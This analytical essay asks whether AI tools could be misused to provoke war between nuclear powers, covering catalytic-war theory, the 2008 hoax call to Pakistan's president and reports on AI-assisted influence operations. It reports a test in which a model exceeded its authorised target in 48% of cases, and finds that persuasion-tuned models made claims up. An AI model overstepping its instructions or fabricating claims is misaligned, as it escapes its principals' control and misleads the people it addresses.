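# Could the misuse of existing AI tools to provoke a war threaten humanity's survival?

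## The question, its terms and the argument step by step

Artificial intelligence (AI) tools that anyone can buy or download can produce realistic video of events that never happened, imitate a person's voice, write propaganda in most major languages and help intruders break into computer networks. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and several of them have long-running disputes with one another. The question is whether someone could use these tools to push two nuclear powers into war, and whether such a war could endanger humanity as a whole as well as the countries fighting it.

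For example, two nuclear-armed neighbours might already be moving troops towards their common border when a fake video shows a general on one side announcing that strikes have begun. Officers on the other side could get calls in the faked voice of a commander they know, while a news agency's hijacked account carries the same false story. A war that starts this way would be a catalytic war, which is strategists' term for a war that a third party deliberately sets off between two states. People feared such wars before AI, but the person behind the video might now need little more than a subscription to an AI tool.

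### Tools and autonomous systems

Existing AI tools are AI systems that anyone can buy, rent or download today and that act on a person's instructions. They include chatbots, generators of images, voices and video, and coding agents, which write and run software. The term excludes systems that an army or an AI company keeps to itself. Autonomous general AI is AI with broad abilities that pursues goals no person has given it and that people cannot easily stop.

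The dividing line is who sets the goal. Products now on sale make it useless to divide by ability, with weak, narrow systems on one side and powerful, general ones on the other. The product page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a model open to ordinary subscribers in late 2026, describes it running loosely defined engineering work for days and coordinating hundreds of subordinate agents, sometimes more than a thousand. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can complete tasks that take a human expert about a working week, though they still fall short of people where the work calls for judgment. The article relays an update from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. That update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also found that the capabilities of public models are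 getting harder to measure. A boundary based on ability would need redrawing every few months, by people less and less sure what the models can do.

*ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying AI agents, defines an autonomous agent as one that makes plans of many steps and uses outside software to reach goals that a user has specified, without asking for approval at each step. "Autonomous" here means unsupervised, which is much weaker than having goals of one's own. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such schemes, distinguishes autonomy (how far an agent acts without its user's involvement) from capability (how well it does on tests), and adds that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat autonomy as one of four separate properties of an agent, along with its efficacy, its generality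 and the complexity of its goals. They hold that full autonomy means the agent's principal, the person for whom it acts, loses control.

The line between misuse and malfunction is sometimes blurred. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, includes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its instructions. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the commercial product's safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, while Astra did so in 0%. Sol had not obviously acquired a purpose of its own. It overreached in carrying out a task that a person had set, which makes it an unreliable tool. If somebody told such an agent to break into a news agency and it carried on into a military network, the first intrusion would be the user's doing and the second a malfunction, but the targeted government might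 be unable to tell the two apart.

### Misuse, accident and structural effect

Discussions of AI risk long divided dangers into misuse and accidents. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that this division left out a large class of dangers, which they called structural. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm. One of their examples is the deepfake, a realistic video, image or audio recording that AI has made or altered to show something that did not happen. An accident is harm from an AI system that behaves in a way nobody intended. A structural danger arises because AI changes the conditions under which people and states act, with no single misuse or fault behind it.

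Their historical example is the railway. According to one well-known account of 1914, interlocking timetables forced European governments to decide quickly whether to mobilise their armies fully or not at all. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, yet they may have helped to start and widen the war. Historians still disagree about how much the timetables mattered.

The same false report can arise in any of these ways. Suppose a defence ministry hears that a neighbour's missiles have hit one of its naval bases.

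- Misuse: someone who wants the two countries to fight has made the footage with a video generator and sent it to journalists and officers.
- Accident: the ministry's own AI system, which summarises incoming messages, has mistaken a training exercise for a real strike.
- Structural effect: a frightened witness has heard an explosion and guessed wrong, as witnesses always have. No AI system has invented or garbled anything. But both armed forces now plan and choose targets with AI, each expects the other to move within minutes, and officers who would once have taken an hour to telephone the base feel that they cannot wait.

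Arresting the forger would have prevented the first report, and better testing of the software would have prevented the second. The danger in the third case has no comparable remedy, which for Zwetsloot and Dafoe is why the distinction matters in practice. When the causes are structural, changing any one person's behaviour leaves the risk roughly the same. They compare such a danger to an avalanche, where asking how the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

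The categories also combine. A forger is most likely to provoke a war where conditions already favor one, so most of the danger from a provocation that counts as misuse can come from conditions the forger did not create.

Some writers use "misuse" more broadly. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, applies it to any catastrophe caused mainly by human decisions rather than by an AI acting against its operators, including wars that begin because automated systems miscalculate. That sense suits a survey of everything short of an AI takeover, but the narrower one works better for a question about provocation, because provoking a war is deliberate.

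### Existential catastrophe and existential risk factor

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a collapse or lock-in from which humanity's long-term prospects never recover. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea in 2002, defining an existential risk as one that, if realized, would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord shortened this to a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses Ord's wording. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord gave two examples besides extinction: a disaster that ruins the environment and leaves the survivors as foragers forever, and a global totalitarian regime that humanity never escapes.

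Extinction would be a simpler test, but it leaves out cases that matter here. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023), a survey of possible definitions, gives the example of an all-out nuclear war that leaves a small number of people living at subsistence level, after which advanced civilisation never re-emerges. The definition Greaves comes closest to endorsing is the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, where "expected" means weighted by probability. The definition uses probabilities because survivors of such a disaster could not be certain that civilisation would never recover. If it required certainty, nobody could say at the time whether the disaster qualified.

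This standard is demanding because "existential" refers to whether the harm is permanent, not to how much people suffer. A nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions of people would not meet it if the survivors rebuilt over a century or two. That war would still be among the worst events in human history, and any government would have reason enough to prevent it.

Greaves also worries about what it takes for one event to "bring about" a catastrophe. Helping a stranger across the road might, through a freak chain of events, lead to a permanent dictatorship a century later, and it seems odd to call the help a catastrophe for that reason. A forged video that led to nuclear war would be a much less remote cause, since its maker wanted a war and could foresee roughly how one might start. But the outcome would still depend on decisions by many other people, including the officer who passed the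 video on, the leader who believed it and the commander who responded. The forgery is best described as a possible cause of a catastrophe, and its importance depends on how likely each of those people is to act that way.

An existential risk factor is something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself. Ord's standard example is great-power war, meaning war between the most powerful countries or blocs. Such a war could leave humanity's prospects intact, as both world wars did. But scientists built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, and rivalry between the great powers then drove the nuclear build-up of the Cold War. Ord told Fitch that ruling out great-power war over the coming century would remove perhaps a tenth of all existential risk.

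Two questions about AI-assisted provocation therefore need separate answers. The first is whether it is an existential risk, meaning that a forged message could lead, with a probability worth worrying about, to a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. The second is whether it increases existential risk by any route. Suppose a forgery sets off a ten-day border war between two nuclear powers, and neither uses a nuclear weapon. The war itself is not an existential catastrophe, but afterwards the two governments expel each other's inspectors, enlarge their arsenals and stop cooperating on pandemics and AI safety. The forgery has then acted as a risk factor, because it has left the world less safe for decades.

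*Catastrophic AI misuse*, published by 80,000 Hours, makes a similar argument about cyberattacks. Even the most damaging attack on a whole society, it argues, would come nowhere near causing extinction, and any existential danger would most likely come from the attack setting off another threat, such as the release of nuclear weapons. Martin gives each scenario two scores, one for its likelihood and one for the chance that it would end in existential catastrophe, and treats those with a high first score and a low second one as possible risk factors. Martin acknowledges that the scores rest on intuition, but keeping them separate prevents the common mistake of concluding that a scenario could end humanity because it will probably happen.

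It is too easy to answer yes to the second question, because almost anything that worsens relations between great powers, such as a tariff or a spy scandal, raises existential risk by some amount. We learn little from calling AI-assisted provocation a risk factor without an estimate of how much it adds to the risk.

### The four premises and the estimate

The direct argument, from the forged message to the end of humanity's prospects, has four premises:

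1. People or governments will make serious attempts to use existing AI tools to provoke a war between nuclear-armed states.
2. Some of those attempts will succeed, in the sense that people with power will believe the deception and act on it.
3. Such action could escalate to nuclear war.
4. The nuclear war could be an existential catastrophe.

If all four premises hold, misuse of existing tools poses an existential risk. Each premise sounds reasonable on its own, which is a weakness of this kind of argument. *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools*, part of a catalogue by the research group AI Impacts, lays out several arguments with the same structure: dangerous technologies exist or could exist, AI speeds their development or widens access to them, and so AI endangers humanity. One objection it records is that such reasoning identifies an effect without showing how strong it is.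 Even if all four premises are true as claims about what could happen, the danger may be too small to notice. The fourth premise especially needs support. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord says one reason he did not rate nuclear war higher among existential risks was that science knew of no pathway from an all-out war with the existing arsenals to human extinction.

Putting the premises in the form of a product forces the issue of size:

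R = A × S × E × X

A is the expected number of serious attempts over some period, say a decade. S is the chance that a given attempt succeeds, meaning that it is believed and acted on. E is the chance that a successful attempt leads to nuclear war, and X is the chance that a nuclear war started this way is an existential catastrophe. R is then the expected number of existential catastrophes from this source over the period. As long as R is far below one, it nearly equals the probability of such a catastrophe.

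An attempt is serious if the people behind it intend to make states fight and have some prospect of reaching the decision-makers. Counting every fake war clip on social media as an attempt would make A enormous and S minute. Their product would be about the same, but multiplying that A by the larger S for serious attempts would greatly overstate the risk.

Each chance also depends on the steps before it. E is the chance of nuclear war once people in authority have been deceived, which may be far higher than the chance of nuclear war in an ordinary month. A crisis makes leaders more likely to believe a forgery and also makes escalation more likely, so an E drawn from calm years would give too low an answer. X refers to the wars that a provocation might plausibly start, and its value would be different for a war between two regional powers with small arsenals than for a war between the United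 States and Russia.

R covers only deliberate provocation that ends in nuclear war, so it excludes accidents. Structural effects count only where they change one of the factors, as when faster military planning raises E by leaving less time to check a report. The border war, with its decades of mistrust, adds to existential risk but not to R. A small R would therefore count heavily against the claim that provocation with AI is an existential risk in its own right, but would leave open how much it matters as a risk factor.

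R is also not yet a measure of what AI contributes. People forged documents, staged incidents and impersonated officials long before they had software to help, and some of them would try to provoke wars in a world with no AI in it. AI's contribution is the difference:

R with AI − R without AI

Researchers make the same comparison for other kinds of misuse. In a 2024 assessment quoted by AI Impacts, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio judged the danger of AI helping with biological weapons by whether a malicious person could obtain a pathogen more easily with AI than with the internet alone. For provocation, the baseline includes whatever a forger, a hacker or an intelligence service could already do without AI.

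Suppose that AI changes only the first two factors, the number of attempts and their success. With the subscript 1 for the world with existing AI tools and 0 for the same world without them, the difference becomes:

(A₁ × S₁ − A₀ × S₀) × E × X

E and X still scale down the result, however much cheaper and more convincing forgery becomes. The difference could even be negative, because leaders who have heard a lot about deepfakes may become slower to believe any recording. If S fell by a larger proportion than A rose, AI would have made this route to war less likely.

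The gain from AI also depends on who uses it. An intelligence service that has employed forgers and linguists for decades can do the same work faster, while a small group that could never have afforded such staff gains a new capability. The baseline therefore has to be set separately for each kind of actor with a reason to want a war between others.

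## Who would try to provoke a war between others

Strategists began to worry about such actors around 1960, when many of them expected nuclear weapons to spread widely. They took the name "catalytic war" from chemistry, where a catalyst sets off a reaction but remains unchanged. They most often suspected a small or new nuclear power, which might start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union while staying out of it.

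Herman Kahn, founder of the Hudson Institute think tank, imagined a government that loses two cities to submarine missiles and cannot tell which of several countries launched them (*Some Problems in the Near Future*, 1962). The danger would be greater if there were an obvious suspect, because a third country could attack and expect the suspect to be blamed. Kahn added that with bombs small enough for a suitcase, even private groups might start a war between two nations. In each case the provoker sets off its own nuclear weapon. Few actors could do that, and their number stayed small because far fewer countries built the bomb than Kahn's generation had feared.

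In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling was more interested in what the two victims would do. He argued that accidents and mischief do not cause wars, because somebody still has to decide to fight. A government that expects to lose its missiles unless it fires first may have to act on a doubtful report. If its missiles would survive an attack, it can take time to find out what happened, and its rival, knowing this, can also wait. Schelling also wanted Washington and Moscow to be able to reassure each other quickly after mischief by a third party.

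By the 1980s both superpowers had missile submarines and other forces that a surprise attack could not wipe out. Henry Rowen discussed catalytic war in *Hawks, Doves, and Owls*, a Harvard study of how a nuclear war might begin. According to The New York Review of Books, he did not think it very likely that a third country's dispute or a terrorist group would draw the superpowers in, and he saw a clear common interest between them. That reasoning concerns two states with large, well-protected arsenals and may not hold for India and Pakistan, or for North Korea and its enemies.

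Johnson (2021), in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, argues that the idea should be reconsidered because a provoker can now start a war without a bomb, by convincing one nuclear-armed government that another is about to attack. Forged recordings, false reports and intrusions into computer networks might do that with few resources, especially in a crisis, when leaders have too much information and too little time and rely on intuition. Johnson thinks that, for a group that wants nuclear destruction, tricking two states into war is becoming a plausible alternative to acquiring a weapon.

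In a summary for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, Johnson illustrates this with invented scenarios. In one, a non-state group deceives two rivals so that each blames the other. In another, a state hires hackers to plant a deepfake of a rival's commanders plotting an attack. Johnson concedes that less sophisticated groups probably can't interfere with early-warning satellites and radars, though AI may change that. Johnson also concedes that a government might expose a fake, or explain it through private channels, before anyone acted.

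Johnson's argument is mostly about the means of provoking a war, and the scenarios assume that somebody wants one. If Johnson is right that these means are becoming easier to obtain, the number of serious attempts will depend mainly on how many people have a motive and are willing to act on it.

### What counts as an attempt

A catalytic provoker wants two other parties to fight and intends to stay out of the fighting. Several familiar kinds of deception look similar but don't fit this definition.

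On the evening of 31 August 1939, SS men posing as Polish saboteurs seized a German radio station at Gleiwitz, near the Polish border, broadcast a short message in Polish and left a murdered man's body behind as evidence. Germany invaded Poland the next morning. The attack was a pretext for a war that Hitler had already chosen and that Germany would fight. It was meant to deceive Germans and foreign opinion, since the Polish government knew it had not attacked the station. A catalytic deception, by contrast, has to fool at least one of the governments that will do the fighting. Kahn treated pretexts separately, warning that a large power might fake a missile launch by a small nuclear state to justify disarming it by force. AI could make such pretexts more convincing, but a government that forges one has already decided on war.

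A state that exaggerates a threat to win an ally's help is harder to classify. Usually it wants protection. It hopes the ally's warships or threats will make the enemy back down, and it expects to do its share of any fighting. But suppose a country losing a war against a nuclear power fakes an attack on its own nuclear-armed ally to draw that ally in. This should count as an attempt at catalytic war because the country, though already fighting, is trying to start a new war between two nuclear powers. It may also be one of the likelier cases, since a government facing defeat has less to lose than one at peace.

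Someone who spreads a false war report for money or attention does not count as trying to provoke a war. Johnson opens the summary with a false news story that drew a nuclear threat from Pakistan's defence minister in 2016, but gives no evidence that the people who made up the story wanted a war. Such people can still help to cause one, but that danger belongs with the wars that nobody intends.

### Motives and restraints

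A state might try to provoke a war between its enemies so that they weaken each other. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a paper on autonomous systems and nuclear stability, describes a country that sees tension rising between two of its nuclear-armed adversaries and expects to gain by turning them against each other. If the two were already fighting a limited war, the third country might hack one side's autonomous weapon to widen the conflict, hoping the confusion would hide its role.

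A state has strong reasons not to provoke a nuclear war between two others. If either victim traced the deception, the provoker would have a nuclear-armed enemy with reason to retaliate. Even if neither did, fallout, refugees and the collapse of trade would reach it. A calculating government would therefore prefer to provoke a border clash or a long diplomatic freeze, though it could not be sure the conflict would stop there. If intelligence services have rarely or never tried to start a war between nuclear powers, the reason is probably not a lack of means, so tools that make deception easier should not change their behaviour much. This inference is uncertain because a state that hid its role well would have left no trace of the attempt.

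Hired hackers and other proxies don't add a separate motive for provoking a war, since most of them want money or a patron's favour. But they weaken one of the patron's restraints, the fear of getting caught. They also create a new risk for the patron, because someone else could pay them to talk. It is best to count an attempt through proxies once, under the state that ordered it.

Militant groups have a motive that is easier to document, although they usually gain from a crisis rather than a nuclear war. *The Unfinished Crisis* (2012), a study from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, describes how India sent forces to the border after Pakistani militants attacked its parliament in December 2001, and Pakistan responded in kind. Pakistan took some of its troops from the Afghan frontier, just as American forces were trying to cut off the retreat of al-Qaeda and Taliban leaders. During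 the Mumbai crisis of 2008, Captain Bill McQuilkin, who ran a crisis team at the Pentagon, speculated that terrorists might want Pakistan to move its nuclear weapons out of storage so that they could seize them. In either case the militants would gain from mobilisation, whereas a nuclear exchange would kill their supporters and destroy their hiding places.

AI may increase the number of groups that try to provoke a war. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) judge it likely that AI-assisted planning will raise the rate of attempted terrorist attacks. They stress that such judgments give only the direction of a change, not its size. Their judgment also covers terrorist attacks in general, few of which aim to make two states fight.

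An apocalyptic group would want the war itself, so neither retaliation nor living in the blast zone would deter it. Such groups are rare. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo underground in 1995, preached that a nuclear war was coming, but it put much of its effort into making its own chemical and biological weapons. Johnson would say that a similar sect today might find forgery easier. The sect would still have to deceive a government, which takes different skills from recruiting believers.

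Lone hoaxers are probably the largest group who might try to provoke a war, and the least equipped. They gain attention, amusement or a sense of having helped a cause, and they risk prison. Many may not consider that their hoax could start a war. The best-documented case of a forged threat from one nuclear power to another seems to have been the work of one man who was already in prison.

### The call to Pakistan's president

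On 26 November 2008, ten gunmen from Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant group based in Pakistan, began an attack on Mumbai that lasted about three days and killed more than 160 people. Late on the 28th, a man telephoned the office of Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and introduced himself as Pranab Mukherjee, India's foreign minister. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, which broke the story, staff were supposed to take down the number and the message, consult the foreign ministry and the high commission, and call back. Senior aides skipped these steps because the situation was so tense, and put the man through. Zardari was conciliatory, but the caller threatened military action unless Pakistan moved at once against the people behind the attack.

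Pakistan's air force was on its highest alert for nearly 24 hours, according to Dawn's sources, and jets with live ammunition patrolled over Islamabad and Rawalpindi. The prime minister hurried back from Lahore. One security official spoke of moving tens of thousands of troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one. A senior official told the paper that war might not have been imminent but that Pakistan could take no chances.

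American officials first heard of the call from a foreign diplomat, the Stimson Center found, and they feared that Pakistan would strike first to prevent an Indian attack. Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, could not reach Mukherjee by phone and began to wonder whether he was avoiding her because India was preparing for war. When they spoke, he denied making the call. By late Saturday, the 29th, the alarm had subsided. American officials later concluded that the same man had tried to reach President Bush through the White House switchboard, where staff found the call suspicious and did not connect it. Someone, possibly the same man, had also tried to reach Rice, but the State Department's operations centre screened him out.

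There is fairly good evidence for the air force alert. A diplomat who knew about the exchanges confirmed Dawn's report to Reuters, and RFE/RL carried the Reuters story. The Washington Times (2008) also reported the alert, though it described the circumstances of the call as unclear. None of these accounts describes Pakistan preparing nuclear weapons for use.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *India dismisses hoax call claim* (2008) reports that Pakistan's information minister insisted the call had come from a verified number at India's foreign ministry. Mukherjee called it a hoax. The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari*, which draws on leaked American cables, reports that an official at the Indian ministry told US diplomats on 1 December that Mukherjee had phoned Zardari, then retracted the statement two days later. The American ambassador concluded that Mukherjee had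 not made the call, and suspected that the official had been misled by talking points Mukherjee's office had prepared in case Zardari rang.

A year later Dawn's *Jailed militant's hoax calls drove India, Pakistan to brink of war* identified the caller as Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant whom Pakistan was holding over the murder of the American journalist Daniel Pearl. Unnamed investigators told the paper that Sheikh had a secret mobile phone with a British SIM card in his cell in Hyderabad, in southern Pakistan. They said he first rang Mukherjee's office and claimed to be Zardari. The operator began checking and promised that the minister would be in touch. The investigators believed that the call from the Delhi number was part of this check, which would explain how each government could feel sure of its own version. Their account is plausible but anonymous, and Pakistan's military spokesman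 did not believe their claim that Sheikh had also got through to the army chief.

It is also uncertain how much of the alarm the hoax caused. NDTV's *Post 26/11, Condoleezza panicked when she couldn't reach Pranab*, which relays Rice's memoir, traces the scare to a real conversation between Mukherjee and Pakistan's foreign minister, Shah Mehmood Qureshi. Mukherjee told Rice he had said that Pakistan was leaving India no choice but to go to war, and that Qureshi had taken this the wrong way. Other accounts of that conversation conflict. Dawn reported that both men described it as cordial, but Bisaria, in *Pakistan foreign minister was in Delhi on 26/11*, writes that Mukherjee sounded furious and told Qureshi, who was visiting India, to leave the country. If Bisaria is right, Zardari's government already had reason to expect trouble before the hoax.

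If Sheikh was the caller, his purpose is no clearer. The investigators thought he wanted to raise tension between the two countries, and Dawn could not establish whether he was acting alone or for Lashkar-e-Taiba. Bisaria suggests he may have called because he was bored in prison.

In 2008, a prisoner with a smuggled phone may have put a nuclear-armed country's air force on alert without using AI. Cases like this are part of the risk that exists without AI. A cloned voice would have made the caller more convincing, but he did not need one in Islamabad. The remedy there was to hang up and call India's foreign ministry, which works however good the imitation is.

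The hoax also failed to start a war, although conditions favoured one. Zardari's civilian government was new and inexperienced, India was furious, and the two countries had fought several wars before. Yet neither side attacked, and a day of telephone calls calmed things down. This is some evidence for Schelling's view that mischief can cause the most harm only when leaders decide hastily. But it is weak evidence about how often such deceptions would lead to war. Even if one in ten did, a single case would still have a 90% chance of ending peacefully.

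There has been one known attempt to provoke a war between India and Pakistan since both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, a rate of about 0.35 a decade. That rate is too high if Sheikh was only amusing himself. It could just as easily be too low, since his call became news because it got through, and a call that an operator cuts off seldom becomes public. Neither Johnson's summary nor Kempkey and colleagues' risk model includes a count of groups that have tried to make nuclear powers fight. A guess of one to a few serious attempts a decade across all pairs of nuclear rivals would fit what little is known, but so would a figure several times larger. Any increase from AI is more likely to come from militants and hoaxers than from states.

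## What AI changes in the cost of disinformation

Disinformation is false or misleading material spread to deceive. Before AI, few militants or hoaxers could afford the staff to tell a lie in several languages, under hundreds of names, for months. A disinformation campaign has five broad stages: making the content, adapting it to an audience, spreading it, gaining the audience's trust and surviving exposure. AI has made the first two very cheap. It has helped much less with spreading content and gaining trust, where most campaigns fail.

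No one seems to have published an estimate of what each stage costs. The best evidence of what AI saves comes from AI companies' regular reports on influence operations (covert campaigns to sway opinion) that they have found among their users and shut down.

### Making and adapting the content

A propagandist can now get a batch of posts from a single request. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user who asked ChatGPT for seven posts at once and was linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. AI-written posts can also pass as human-written. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha et al., 2025) cites research in which people rated AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than human-written ones.

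But writing was never most of the expense. The same Rybar user asked ChatGPT to edit plans for interfering in African politics. The plans included recruiting local agents and staging large events, and the most ambitious project would have cost up to $600,000 a year. If writing and translation made up a fifth of that (an invented share), making them free would still leave a cost of up to $480,000 a year.

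Some operators don't use AI even for their articles. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes users in Russia who promoted the International Burke Institute, a think tank that claimed to be in Israel. OpenAI's investigators checked 36 articles that the institute's website linked to experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, some with the wrong author's name attached. Operators can copy a real scholar's essay for free, and they don't need AI to make it read like scholarship.

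AI saves more on adapting text for foreign readers. For a small group that wants to deceive people in another country, fluent writing in that country's language is probably the largest saving. One campaign defended an alleged Russian cult leader whom police had arrested in Argentina. Its users, in places as far apart as Pakistan and Armenia, wrote their requests in English or Russian and got back Argentine Spanish. The Burke operators told ChatGPT to remove any sign that they were Russian. The institute's website, which they did not write with ChatGPT, was clumsier. One article called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", after the Slavic word for a traffic light.

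Refusals by AI companies add little to the cost of a disinformation campaign. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. By the end of the month, the user had returned to ask for help polishing a status report, and the campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user also mentioned Chinese models that the operators ran on their own machines, where no company could refuse their requests or monitor what they did.

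### Spreading it and gaining trust

AI can write posts, but it can't supply the followers who see them. OpenAI traced six of the seven Rybar posts to different accounts on X. One got more than 150,000 views and another got 57. All the posts came from one request, so the text can't explain the gap, but the first account had over 600,000 followers and the second had 827.

The campaign against Takaichi had the same problem, even though the organisation behind it had hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Its YouTube videos got single-digit views, and the most popular image that OpenAI found on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, got 108 views. By the operators' own count, platforms removed almost 200 of their accounts within days.

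AI helps with the routine work of running accounts. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users who posted about American data centres and asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage replies across several platforms. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) found no meaningful spread of their campaign beyond its own activity.

Trust is harder to automate, and the most successful operators still rely on people to earn it. In October 2026, OpenAI exposed a Russian operation in Latin America that ran a front called the Social Research Center. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, the center's local employees interviewed experts and wrote reports in good faith, without knowing whom they worked for. NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Shut Down Russian, Iranian Propaganda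 Networks Using ChatGPT* (2026) reports that these employees produced most of the center's original content. The Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write up their work for their superiors.

One of their schemes shows on a small scale how to set two other parties against each other. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators claimed to have posed as a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera. Some Ukrainians admire Bandera as a nationalist leader, while many Poles remember that his movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament proposed barring Bandera's supporters from entry. The deception in Peru stirred up an old quarrel between Poland and Ukraine,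 and it depended much more on a believable letterhead than on AI.

OpenAI grades operations from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale. At grade 3, an operation has spread across several platforms and communities, and at grade 4 it has reached mainstream media. The names of the October operations come from Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*, and the Iranian grades come from *OpenAI Bans Russia and Iran-Linked Accounts Over Secret Influence Operations* by CoinGape, a cryptocurrency news site.

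| Operation, with month of OpenAI's report in 2026 | What the operators did | Reach | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolling Stone, February | Defended the alleged cult leader in Argentina | Pages with a few hundred followers; some articles on regional news sites | Low 4 |
| No Bell, February | Wrote pro-Russian articles for African media, many under an invented scholar's name | One page with about 3,000 followers; articles on mainstream news sites | Low 4 |
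| Fish Food, February | Supplied posts to Rybar and to accounts with no open link to it | Over 150,000 views for one post; no pickup by mainstream news | High 3 |
| Burke Institute, August | Promoted a think tank full of copied research | Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each; few views elsewhere | Low 3 |
| Dark Clark, October | Ran the Social Research Center | Public comments by politicians in several countries | 5 |
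| Bogus Bylines, October | Pitched articles about the US-Iran war as seven invented journalists | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | 4 for the articles, 2 for social media posts |

Operators did better when they got stories into established outlets than when they posted through fake accounts, because established outlets already have readers who trust them. On the scale OpenAI uses to grade these operations, a 6 is for campaigns that bring about a policy response or other concrete action, or that call for violence. A deception that caused armies to move would be a 6. The highest grade OpenAI has given to an operation it disrupted is a 5, which it has given only once.

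These reports could understate the danger, since OpenAI can report only the misuse it catches among its own users. They could also overstate it, because the October operators inflated their results with misleading calculations and asked ChatGPT to find events they could claim credit for. The companies also pick striking cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes its examples as the most notable and novel ones, not as typical misuse.

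Gaining people's trust could become even easier if AI becomes able to maintain convincing characters for months. In 2025 Anthropic shut down an operation for hire that used its Claude model to run more than 100 social media accounts. The accounts reached tens of thousands of real users, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025). The Hacker News (2025) adds that the operators cared more about keeping the accounts active than about going viral.

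Schroeder and colleagues expect such networks to become "swarms", meaning groups of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, coordinate, adapt to people's reactions and need little supervision. That would suit a provoker, who can't know when the next crisis will come and needs an audience ready when it does. But the swarm would have to escape notice for the months or years before then. Swarms remain mostly a forecast. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, an October 2026 study of African politics, concludes that the components are emerging but that nobody has yet shown wide deployment of fully autonomous networks. Google's threat researchers, reviewing late 2025, had seen no influence operators gain a breakthrough capability from AI. However, a later Google report describes Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign, using AI-made media in bulk to fake a consensus.

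### Surviving exposure

Platforms used to catch fake networks by looking for accounts that posted the same words at the same times. AI makes these networks harder to catch because it can give every account its own wording and posting times. But it can also expose them, because users of a company's chatbot leave a record with that company. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told KJZZ that the Russian underlings in the October case had used AI as a shortcut and that "it helped get them caught".

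Correcting a falsehood after people have read it works better than warning them in advance. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments in which 1,223 participants read a misleading article written by AI. Warnings beforehand lowered their general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. Corrections afterwards reduced that influence, but only a warning and a correction together eliminated it.

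A correction has to arrive in time, though. A provocation needs to be believed only until somebody acts on it, unlike a campaign to swing an election, which must hold up for months. Exposing the deception the next morning might help end the fighting, but it would be too late to prevent it.

### What the persuasion experiments found

Cheap content matters only if it changes minds. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports what are probably the largest experiments on this. Nearly 77,000 British adults each discussed a political issue with one of 19 AI models, for nine minutes on average. They rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

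Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved people about 7 points, and talking with the model moved them 3.6 points further, or 52% more. A month after talking with an earlier model, GPT-4o, participants still showed about two-fifths of the original shift. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that a study in Nature found smaller effects on voters. In that study, about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

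The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told them to concentrate on facts and evidence, their persuasive effect rose from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Giving them information about the person they were talking to added only 0.4 points on average. The instruction to use facts also made the claims less reliable. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time with that instruction, compared with 78% without it. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that a model that runs out of good evidence starts making claims up. Yet telling a model to fabricate did not make it more persuasive.

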